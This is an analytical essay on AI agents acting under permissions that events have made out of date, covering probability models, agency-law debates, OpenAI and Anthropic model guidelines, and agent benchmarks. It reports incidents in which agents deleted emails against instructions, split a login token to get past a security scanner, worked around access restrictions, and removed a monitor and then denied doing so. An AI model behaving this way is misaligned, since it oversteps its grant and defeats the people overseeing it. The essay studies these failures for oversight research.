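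The value of λ here is invented for illustration, but Anthropic's data give a rough indication of how often users change the requirements. Users interrupted between 5 and 9 percent of turns, depending on their experience, and about 5 percent of those interruptions were to change the requirements, or roughly one turn in every 200 to 400. If the average turn lasted ten minutes, which is probably too long given the median of 45 seconds, that would be between 0.015 and 0.027 changes an hour, several times the rate in the table. But those users were watching the agent and often reacting to what it had just produced. Users who are away have fewer reasons to change the requirements, and lawyers issue orders less often than programmers change requirements.

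Real changes are also spread unevenly over time, because companies make most decisions during office hours. If λ were 0.015 for eight working hours each weekday and zero otherwise, the average over those days would still be 0.005. An eight-hour daytime run would then have an 11 percent chance of a relevant change, and an overnight run would have none. The migration, which spans 32 working hours, would have a 38 percent chance.

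The formula also requires changes to be independent of each other, and they are not. A lawsuit may bring an order to keep records, a spending freeze and the departure of a manager within the same week. For a given average number of changes, this clustering makes any particular grant less likely to be affected by a change. But it makes the bad weeks worse, and one legal order can make the grants of twenty agents outdated at once. An agent's own work can also cause a change, for example if lawyers notice records they had forgotten about because of a half-finished migration.

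### What builds up during a long run

A relevant change does no damage until the agent takes a step that depends on what changed, and long runs contain more steps between contacts with the principal. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 960 actions in eight hours, and few people would approve them one at a time. In requests that Anthropic's business customers sent to its models, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). Anthropic suggested that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

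The Claude model that classified those actions estimated that about 0.8 percent were irreversible. If each action independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would include at least one more often than not. Irreversible steps also tend to come late. Programmers test code before they release it, and the migration agent has to copy and check the records before it can delete the originals. At the rate in the table, the chance that the grant is outdated rises from 0.5 percent at the end of the first hour, when the agent is still copying and a mistake would do little harm, to 26 percent by hour 60, when it deletes the originals. An average over all the agent's actions would understate the risk of the deletion, which happens when the grant is oldest.

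Meanwhile, the principal has probably turned to other work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) noted that many software developers now run agents on several tasks at once, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its own researchers doing the same throughout the day. A manager who hears about the lawyers' order on Tuesday must remember that an agent is working on the records, realise that its instructions include deletion, and get a message to it. This is easy an hour after giving the instructions, but harder after two days in which the manager has also dealt with six other agents.

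In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved fewer steps in advance than beginners but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent. They seem to have replaced advance approval with supervision. But they were present while the agent worked, and this kind of supervision ends when the user leaves.

### Agents whose work never finishes

Unlike the migration, a scheduled task may have no end after which its permission stops mattering. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to order 40 boxes of printer paper on the first of each month. Each run takes two minutes and would count as trivial in a study of turn lengths. But the permission dates from the day the owner set up the task. If the shop replaces its printers in March, the April order relies on an outdated permission, even though the agent has worked for only a few minutes in total.

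Anthropic's sample of business traffic contained a good deal of this standing work. The company had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for independence and for risk. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for independence, automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and watching email for urgent business messages 7.5. All three scored below 2 for risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for independence and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

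Consumers now give standing permissions to personal agents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through any accounts the user has connected, and that they have been available to subscribers paying $20 a month since December 2, 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

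For agents like these, the formula puts the probability of a relevant change close to 1. At the illustrative rate, it reaches 97 percent within 30 days. A household's standing instructions probably go out of date more slowly than a company's, but they stay in force for years. A child outgrows the brand of baby formula that the agent reorders, or a user stops speaking to a friend whose birthday dinner the agent still books. Most of the agent's other permissions are still valid, so nothing prompts the user to review the full list.

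Users of a personal agent talk to it often, perhaps every day. Whether that keeps its permissions current depends on what they talk about, since the agent will not learn from a chat about train times that it should stop the formula order. Setting an end date for each permission would limit the damage, but it requires deciding how long each one should last.

### Would faster agents solve the problem?

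Agents are getting faster, which should reduce the risk under the formula. If the migration agent worked ten times as fast, it would reach the deletion at hour 6 instead of hour 60, and the chance of a relevant change before then would fall from 26 percent to 3 percent.

A faster agent leaves less time for someone to learn of a change and call off the deletion. Suppose that any change takes 24 hours to reach someone who then calls it off. The slow agent would wrongly delete the records only if the first change came after hour 36, which has about a 9 percent chance of happening. The fast agent would delete them before anyone could intervene, but the chance of a change before then is only 3 percent. The fast agent is still safer, though by a factor of three instead of nearly nine.

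The benefit is smaller if people use the time saved to hand over more work. Ten consecutive 8-hour jobs, each with a fresh grant, produce 0.39 outdated grants on average, slightly more than the 0.33 from a single 80-hour job. The total time worked under outdated grants still falls, from 14 hours to about 1.6, because the principal can account for changes at each new grant. If the principal instead approves all ten jobs at the start, the last job begins with a grant that is already 72 hours old, and most of that reduction is lost.

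Anthropic's study comes closest to testing which effect is stronger. Faster models and the use of several agents in parallel should have shortened turns, while more ambitious tasks should have lengthened them. Typical turns stayed about the same length, and the longest nearly doubled before the dip in January. Over those months, speed did not shorten the longest runs, which account for most of the exposure, but three months of data from one product are not enough to establish what will happen as models improve.

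Some delays also don't depend on the agent's speed. A supplier takes two days to reply, a large copy takes a night to run, and a company may allow deletions only outside business hours. A faster model would write the migration script sooner but still have to wait for the same Wednesday evening slot. Speed doesn't reduce the risk that a standing permission is out of date either, because an agent that orders the paper in two seconds instead of two minutes still orders it under last year's instruction.

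## Should an agent follow the original words or what the principal would now want?

A migration agent was told to delete the customer records, but at hour 60, having read the lawyers' notice, it has good evidence that the manager would no longer give that instruction. A human agent's authority to delete the records would very probably have ended on Tuesday, but the designer of an AI agent still has to choose whether it should follow the words of the instruction or do what the principal would want now. Under a compromise called the asymmetric rule, a change of facts can justify the agent in doing less than the principal authorized, but never more.

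### The case for the original words

Agents can be wrong about what people want, and even a fairly accurate one would be wrong often. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 of an agent's planned steps relies on an outdated authorization, and that the agent detects 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the steps with valid authorizations. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 90 outdated authorizations and wrongly flag 495 valid ones. If it acted on its suspicions, it would override more than five valid instructions for each outdated one it caught.

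The agent may also not know the fact that explains a strange instruction. For example, the manager might have agreed an exception with the lawyers by phone. One reason OpenAI writes explicit rules for its models, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what safeguards exist outside the conversation.

Another worry is that an agent could justify anything by guessing what its principal would now want. If "spend at most $4,000" means "unless I would want you to spend more", the limit holds only when the agent predicts that the principal would still want it. An auditor can check a $5,000 bill against a $4,000 limit, but not against what the manager would have said on Wednesday night. The agent's own account of its reasons may also be unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core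 values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

Finally, an agent's prediction of what its principal would decide does not replace the principal's decision. Someone who is certain to accept a job offer, for example, may still be entitled to accept it themselves.

### The case for present wishes

The instruction to "delete the originals" mattered as evidence of what the manager wanted, which was to have the company on one database with no old copies lying around. The manager could not have listed every exception on Monday morning, and would have expected a sensible contractor to recognize them without a list. DeMott's view of the agent as an extension of the principal also supports following what the manager wanted over the literal words.

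An agent that follows the original words still has to guess what they mean. It has to decide whether "customer records" includes former customers and whether backups count as originals, and it can only decide by working out what the manager was trying to achieve. If it may use everything it knew on Monday to interpret the instruction, it is hard to see why it should ignore what it learned on Tuesday.

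"What the principal would now want" means what the manager would want after hearing about the lawyers' order, with the same aims and judgment as before. The test for an outdated grant uses the same standard. If the agent instead imagines a manager who is calmer, wiser or better informed about databases, the imagined manager's wishes will start to resemble the agent's own opinions.

Requiring the agent to name a new fact partly addresses the worry that guessing what the manager wants could justify anything. The company can check whether the lawyers forbade deletion on Tuesday, but not whether the manager would, deep down, be happier keeping the records. Even with such a fact, the agent usually knows much more about what the manager would reject than about what the manager would choose instead. On hearing of the order, the manager might leave the records where they are, move them to a legal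 archive or ask the lawyers to narrow the order.

### Doing less but never more

Under the asymmetric rule, the agent may act only on the stronger of those two inferences. It has good evidence that the manager would not want the records deleted, so it may skip the deletion, pause or ask. It may not set up a legal archive, because nobody has authorized one and the manager might not want it.

The costs of a mistake also differ. Let p be the probability that the principal would now refuse a step, L the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and D the cost of delay if the authorization was sound after all. If a pause always prevents the loss, then going ahead has an expected cost of pL and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Pausing is better when

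p > D / (D + L).

If wrongly deleting the records would cost $500,000 and keeping them for another night would cost $1,000, the agent should pause whenever p is above about 0.2 percent. This threshold is so low that the agent should probably confirm almost any deletion of this kind, with or without a notice. The calculation is much less reliable for an action outside the grant, because the principal never considered that action and the agent would have to guess both its costs and the chance of approval.

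Forgery is another reason for the asymmetry. Anyone who can post to the ticket queue can pretend to be the lawyers. A fake order to keep the records would use some storage and cause some delay, but a fake order to send them to "outside counsel" could give every customer's details to a thief. An agent that never does more than its principal authorized would obey only the first. It might obey such orders repeatedly, though, so a malicious or over-cautious colleague could keep the migration from ever finishing.

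An agent can also disobey by doing less than it was told to do. An agent that quietly skipped the deletion and reported the migration complete would leave the company believing it held no old copies. An agent should therefore be able to rely on the rule only if it reports what it left undone and which fact made it stop.

### When stopping does harm

The rule is easy to apply to a deletion, because leaving the records alone preserves everyone's options, but harder to apply to a payment. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier $2,000 by midnight or lose a discount worth $8,000. At 21:00 the warehouse reports that some of the goods arrived damaged, and nobody at the company answers the agent's message. The most the company can lose by paying is $2,000, so with D at $8,000 the formula favours withholding payment only if p is above 80 percent. Many companies would pay and then claim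 a refund, so the agent should probably pay. The asymmetric rule allows this, since it *permits* doing less without requiring it. Paying only $1,000 as a compromise might forfeit the discount and still put money at risk.

When a migration is half finished, it can be unclear which option does "less." Suppose the job also includes switching the company's software to the new database. The agent has switched the website but not the billing system when it reads a notice that puts the project in doubt. If it stops at once, new orders go into one database and payments into the other, and the mismatch grows every hour. Switching the billing system would finish a step the manager approved. Switching the website back would restore Monday's arrangement, but the manager never asked for that. Stopping takes the fewest actions, but it may change the company's systems the most. A sensible reading of the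 rule lets the agent finish the approved step if that leaves the systems stable and somebody can reverse it later. Switching the website back is harder to justify unless the original grant covered it.

The asymmetric rule is weakest when only an unauthorized act can prevent the harm. Suppose the old database sits on rented servers, the rental ends on Thursday at midnight, and renewing it would take the agent $600 over its budget. If the agent spares the records on Wednesday but doesn't renew the rental, the hosting company will erase them a day later. An agent following the principal's present wishes would renew, while one following the asymmetric rule would contact everyone it could and let the rental lapse if nobody replied. Section 665 of the German Civil Code would be more flexible here because it makes an exception for danger.

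If an agent may never exceed its grant, it may be unable to prevent a loss in an emergency. An exception for emergencies would also let the agent exceed its grant when it is mistaken about the emergency or someone has deceived it. A better solution is for the principal to add a small reserve to the grant in advance, say $1,000 to be spent only on preserving data. A principal who didn't think of this bears any loss that results from the agent staying within its grant.

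### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for its models, draws on both positions. The October 27, 2025 version requires a model with a long task to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause. The model must stay within this scope even if leaving it would seem to serve the user ("No exceptions apply"), and it must ask if it needs a wider one.

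Within that scope, the model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, without pursuing goals that the instruction does not state or logically require. For example, it may advise a user on dealing with a difficult colleague but must not itself message the colleague. One of OpenAI's sample conversations closely matches the asymmetric rule. A user asks the model to remove old promotional emails, using the word "deleting". In the approved reply, the model offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them, and waits for an answer. An agent could presumably ask the migration manager a similar question, even though the manager expressly requested deletion.

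Later instructions supersede earlier ones of the same authority if they contradict them or make them irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering the time between messages. The model should also disregard an instruction it suspects is a mistake, such as one with a missing "not". If an instruction seems to conflict with what the user intends, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

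These rules do not directly cover an instruction that was right when given but that later events have made out of date. Only a later message with enough authority can supersede an instruction, and the lawyers' notice would not normally qualify, because text that reaches a model through its tools has no authority by default. The notice can still be evidence of what the manager intends, so the best reading is that the agent should ask before deleting. OpenAI comes closest to addressing changed facts when it warns about users who tell a model to follow a web page that an attacker has since altered. The model should ask in that case too, but the problem is tampering rather than an ordinary change of circumstances.

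In another sample conversation, a user wants to attend meetings in London, and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings. Suppose the user agrees, and two hours later an email arrives cancelling the meetings. The agreed scope still covers the flights and the user has sent no new instruction, so the model has only the general advice about intent to guide it.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models now need good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. But the new text addresses the dispute over literal readings much more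 directly. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions purely literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own.

Models should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, which is close to the test for whether an authorization is out of date. They may raise these points with the user. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that a model must not substitute its prediction of the user's choice for the user's actual choice.

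This advice works well for OpenAI's example of an angry email that the user may regret, because the user is there to answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about hard cases. The migration is a harder case because the manager may not reply when the agent asks about the deletion. Monday's instruction is then still the only decision anyone has made, even if the agent predicts that the manager would cancel it. The asymmetric rule lets the agent hold off on deleting the records, although respect for the manager's decisions could seem to favour going ahead. Under this rule, a prediction can be reason enough to put off an irreversible step without being enough to authorize a different one.

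Under the new version, users can now also override the principle on limiting side effects, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the two most recent versions. But without "explicit and specific permission", a model should not impose a much larger burden on the user than the request naturally implies. Renewing the server rental might well count as such a burden. Models must also obey authorized people who tell them to pause or stop, and no user or developer can override that rule.

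Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document, used in training, that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude and explains the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Explaining the reasons could help when facts change, since a model given the reason for a limit is better able to detect when that reason no longer applies. It also leaves more to the model's judgment, which worries defenders of the original words. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, and Constantin reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its own models.

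### Principals who want to be held to a plan

Sometimes a principal gives an instruction to guard against their own later wishes. Suppose a collector tells a shopping agent in January to spend no more than $300 a month, because they have a weakness for late-night auctions. At 23:30 one night in March, the collector tells the agent to bid $900 on a watch.

This case is a problem for the view that the agent should follow present wishes, because the collector's present wish is clear. The January limit isn't outdated in the way the deletion order is, since the collector foresaw this temptation and set the limit because of it. That the collector now feels the temptation is therefore a reason to take the limit seriously.

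If later instructions simply superseded earlier ones, the agent would place the bid. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in OpenAI's 2026 version that calls for something in between. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it immediately would wrongly ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding.

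Asking a single question respects both wishes and leaves the final decision with the user, as agency law would. But it is weak protection against temptation, since the collector can answer "exception" in a second. Someone who wants a firmer limit could tell the agent in January to wait until the next morning before acting on any request to raise the limit. Under agency law the collector could probably cancel that instruction too, so a cap set with the bank would be more secure.

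To tell a deliberate commitment from an oversight, the agent should first look at why the principal set the limit. If the collector instead asks for a $700 flight to a funeral, the request exceeds the same $300 limit but has nothing to do with auctions. The collector probably never considered such a case, so the agent can book the flight after at most a quick check. Wording such as "even if I ask you to" is strong evidence of a commitment, and so is a later request that brings a stronger desire but no new information. If the agent knows only the number and not the reason for it, it often won't be able to tell. It could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking, when someone sets a limit, what to do if they later want to exceed it.

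Commitments also cover only the pressures the principal foresaw. If the migration manager had written "delete the originals even if people complain" because the sales team always wants to keep old data, the agent should ignore a complaint from sales but not the lawyers' order.

### The choices at hour 60

Under the three approaches, the migration agent would do the following on Wednesday at 21:00, assuming it has no separate duty to confirm deletions.

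| What the agent knows | Original words | Informed present wishes | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read the lawyers' notice | Delete | Keep the originals, and take further steps to protect them if the manager would want that | Keep the originals, tell the manager, and take no steps outside the grant |
| It has seen no sign of the order, which only the manager knows about | Delete | Delete, because nothing suggests that the manager's wishes have changed | Delete |
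| It knows that the manager has left, but not about the order | Delete | Probably delete, because the company still seems to want the new database | May delete, but may also wait and ask someone else at the company |

The notice makes the biggest difference. Even someone who distrusts the agent's guesses would find it hard to defend an agent that reads the notice and deletes the records anyway, because it could simply ask. The asymmetric rule is the best default in this case because it prevents the deletion without giving the agent any new powers, although the records would still be lost if the server rental ran out and nobody replied.

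When only the manager knows about the order, all three approaches lead to the same mistake, because the agent has learned nothing relevant between Monday and hour 60.

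## Do AI agents notice when an instruction no longer fits?

AI agents often do not notice, even when the user says plainly that the request has changed. In two sets of tests published in September and October 2026, every model fully completed fewer than half of the tasks in which the user revised the request partway through. Almost no tests cover cases like the database migration, where the agent has to work out for itself that Monday's instruction no longer fits after a lawyers' notice.

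Acting on an outdated permission and forgetting a limit that still applies are separate faults, so doing well on a test for one is little evidence that an agent avoids the other.

### When the user changes the request

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that happen without an attack, includes a run in which an agent finds a team meeting in a calendar and asks whether to cancel it. The user says yes, but adds in the same message that the meeting is with an outside partner and tells the agent not to go ahead. The agent cancels it anyway. This is only one run, and a reply that opens with "yes" is easy to misread.

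In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with a test called IntentFlux. They turned tasks that had established grading methods, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, into conversations. In each one, a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for the result. For example, the user might name one programming language and later switch to another. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. The final task was the same as the original, so they could compare how each model did in the conversation with how it did when given the whole task in one message.

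Eight models each attempted 125 tasks in every condition. They earned full marks on 58 to 64 percent of tasks when given the task in one message, but on only 18 to 26 percent in the conversations with the most replaced and withdrawn material. GPT-5.4, for instance, fell from 61 to 22 percent.

Conversation length alone does not explain the drop. In a control, the user gave the complete task at the start and then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message and far above the 0.469 for conversations of the same length with changes. But the control also gave the models the whole task at once, so some of the drop may come from having to piece a task together from scattered messages rather than from outdated instructions.

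The models frequently left withdrawn requirements out of the final answer, as they should, but often made subtler errors. In tasks that involved calling a software tool, a common mistake was to accept the user's new value but put it in the wrong field. An old requirement can also still affect the agent's work if the agent based a plan on it before the user dropped it.

In another experiment, the researchers gave one model a correct list of the current requirements just before it answered, with the old conversation still in its context. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, well short of the 0.778 it scored when working from a single message. An agent seems to work less well with old instructions in its context, even when it also has a correct list of what its principal now wants.

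In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on websites and changed the user's request while the agents worked. In one example, a user asks for a flight that is not overnight, then says that an overnight one is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The researchers delivered each change when the agent reached a set stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results, so that different agents received it at comparable points. The test had 181 tasks, and an agent could take up to 100 actions on each.

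| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met | Suitable reaction straight after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | 68.8% |

The agents reacted suitably to about two-thirds of the changes, but even then they did not always meet the revised requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 met 68 percent of them after a suitable first reaction and 63 percent after a wrong one. An agent could adjust its search at once and still break the new requirement later. Another agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose a more expensive one.

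The changes don't explain all of the low success rates. On 30 of the tasks, the researchers also tested giving the agents every requirement at the start. Compared with that, giving the requirements one at a time improved the score in 32 percent of cases, worsened it in 28 percent and made no difference in the rest. But those 30 tasks only added requirements, and an outdated authorization is more like a requirement that has been replaced. The DeepSeek model, which had the highest success rate, also judged the results.

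Agents can overreact to a change as well as ignore it. According to *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026), current agents tend either to start again or to keep answering the request the user has abandoned. On one set of tasks, redoing work that was still valid made up 43 percent of the cost of starting again. In DynaRev, restarting in a fresh browser lowered the DeepSeek model's average score from 0.647 to 0.586, while rewriting all the instructions so far as one up-to-date request raised it to 0.718. A migration agent that abandoned the copying because of the lawyers' order would make the same kind of mistake, since only the authorization to delete is out of date.

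These tests cover the easiest form of the problem, in which the user knows about the change and tells the agent by revising the request, which replaces the old authorization. An agent that fails these tests is unlikely to do better when it must infer the change from something it reads.

### When the world changes

Some tests change the agent's surroundings instead of the request. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone built at Meta, with 12 apps and a clock that keeps running while the agent thinks. Messages and replies from other people arrive during a task. In one scenario, the user is due to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to update the calendar if Kaida suggests another property or time.

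Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning succeeded in 42 percent of these "adaptability" scenarios, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting in 40 percent. On scenarios that mainly required a long series of actions, they succeeded in 62 and 69 percent, respectively. These models are from 2025 and current ones would probably do much better, so the gap between the two kinds of scenario is more informative than the scores.

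Slow reasoning also caused failures. GPT-5 at its high setting failed every scenario with a deadline, such as ordering a cab if nobody had replied within three minutes. When the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking, it succeeded in 34 percent. An agent that reasons at length about whether the situation has changed may reach the right answer too late to act on it.

Gaia2 is also easier than the migration because the user tells the agent in advance that Kaida may reply and what to do if she does, and the software alerts the agent to important events before its next step. In the migration, the manager said nothing on Monday about legal orders, so the agent would have to realise without prompting that the lawyers' notice affects a deletion planned for the next day.

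### How much of the 19.2 percent concerns change?

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues reported that agents acted outside the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of runs. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, expanded 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed actions that the user had not authorized and left them technically possible. For example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

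The study covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 10.5 percent of runs, and the worst, which used GLM 5.3, in 26.6 percent. The overall rate was 19.1 percent with more reasoning and 19.3 percent with less. Combinations that finished more tasks did not overstep less often.

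The study is mainly about agents exceeding a grant that has not changed. Each task put the agent under one of 14 kinds of pressure, and three of these involve change:

- The agent's memory holds an expired instruction that still seems to apply, although the agent could discover that the context has changed.
- A technical system no longer works as its documentation describes.
- The social situation has shifted while the instruction has stayed the same.

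Another pressure is closer to forgetting, in which a large amount of material blurs a limit that the agent read early on. The researchers did not publish separate rates for these pressures, so the share of the 19.2 percent that comes from change is unknown. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure was malicious text planted by an outsider. The other 168 tasks were spread across twelve pressures, three of which involved change.

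The simulated user's wishes also never changed, and the researchers limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns. The tasks came from situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This does not prove that asking helps, because agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. In 68 percent of the runs where an agent both asked the user something and overstepped, the first question came only after the first unauthorized action.

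### How a limit drops out of a long run

Compaction led to unapproved deletions in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. It typically happens when the conversation and the results of the agent's actions fill 90 to 95 percent of the space the model has for text. A reset can lose more information, because it may discard the conversation without leaving a summary.

The agent can recover much of what a summary leaves out by rereading its files. But a rule the user typed once may exist only in the conversation. If the summary omits that rule, the agent has nothing to reread, and the next summary is based on text that already lacks it.

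*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked this loss in tasks where agents had to rebuild an existing program. The agents had three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software's instructions expressly called for including constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting about 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex about 2.7.

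An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. In the inbox experiment, the summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. Some agents in the rebuilding tasks cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting cannot explain why.

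Repeating the rule helps, but it may not fully solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the job from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so a reminder to wait would have conflicted with the new job description.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in high-risk scenarios, where agents never broke their limits when compaction preserved them but broke them in 87 percent of runs when compaction left them out. Together, these experiments suggest that the danger comes mostly from what a summary omits or distorts, and much less from the shortening itself.

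### Summer Yue's inbox

The inbox experiment was modelled on a real incident. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to." According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

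Yue's explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She was not certain that this was the full explanation. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed one. The later experiment makes her explanation plausible but cannot establish what happened in her inbox.

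When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This is only weak evidence that the agent hadn't forgotten the rule when it acted, because her question mentioned the rule and a model's account of its own past reasons is often unreliable.

Yue's wishes had not changed when the deletions began, so the agent had lost a limit she set and was not relying on an outdated permission. A separate problem is that her messages telling it to stop withdrew any permission it might have been acting on, but the withdrawal did not take effect until she reached the computer.

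### OpenAI's long-running agents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused staff access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. It restored limited access after adding new tests, further training and a monitor that reviews the whole run.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model trained to remember them kept to its users' wishes for longer. OpenAI published no figures for either effect, so it is unclear how quickly memory worsens or how much the training helped.

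Forgetting does not obviously explain the two main incidents in the report. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked its access. In the other, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token. The model split the token into pieces and openly stated that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

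In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the work on remembering instructions but argued that a model willing to get around its restrictions to finish a task has a deeper fault. The scanner incident supports that view, because a better memory would only have reminded the model of a restriction it already knew about.

A later case looks more like memory loss. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes the October 17, 2026 entry from OpenAI's short reports on misbehaviour by its own agents. After a mid-task reset, an agent took up an unrelated, malicious email task. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them or sent anything.

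This agent seems to have lost its assignment, along with any limits on it. The email task was never part of that assignment, so the agent was not acting on an outdated authorization. Zava notes that one report is not enough to tell how often resets lead to such behaviour, and recommends reloading the task and its limits from a separate record before the agent resumes.

### What no test yet measures

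None of these tests measures whether an agent stops when only indirect signs suggest that its principal has changed their mind. In IntentFlux and DynaRev, the user announces every change. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates users whose wishes shift over time, but it also assumes that they announce the change immediately after the agent first reports back. An announcement gives researchers a clear moment from which to score the agent, but a grant is most likely to stay outdated when nobody has announced a change.

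In the migration, an indirect sign might be a colleague asking for a copy of the old database "for the court case", or a project page marked "on hold". Neither proves that the manager would now refuse the deletion. A fair test would therefore need pairs of tasks that contain the same sign, where the sign reflects a real change in one task and has an innocent explanation in the other. It would also have to count the valid steps an agent held up, because otherwise an agent that stopped at every possible sign would score best.

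DynaRev's limit of 100 actions is also far too short to test whether an agent will act on a fact it learned much earlier, even though agents can now finish tasks that take a person a week. The migration agent, for example, reads the notice at hour 29 and is due to delete the records at hour 60, perhaps after several compactions. To stop, it would have to recognize on reading the notice that it matters, keep it in memory, and connect it with the deletion more than a day later.

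Most of the errors in these tests would also be easy to correct. An agent that searches for the wrong flight can search again, but one that deletes the only copy of a record cannot get it back. Agents might be more alert to changes before an irreversible step, but nobody seems to have measured this. The closest evidence, from the 19.2 percent study, is not encouraging. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

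## How long should a grant last before it expires?

Agents often miss changes and sometimes have no way to learn of them, so a principal needs limits, such as expiry, that work even if nobody notices a change. If only the manager knows about the lawyers' order, the migration agent has no reason to stop, but it would have to stop on Tuesday evening if its grant ended then. The best lifetime depends on how burdensome renewals are, how often circumstances change, and how much damage the agent could do before the next renewal. Irreversible steps need a separate check even when the lifetime is short.

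### Five ways to end a grant automatically

| What ends the grant | In the migration | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A set time | All access ends on Thursday at 17:00 | Any earlier change |
| A number of uses | The agent may delete once | A change before the first use |
| A spending cap | Work stops at $4,000 | Harm that costs almost nothing to cause, such as a deletion |
| The end of a stage | Permission to copy ends when the copies match | A change during the stage |
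| Completion of the task | All access ends when the originals are gone | A change while the task drags on |

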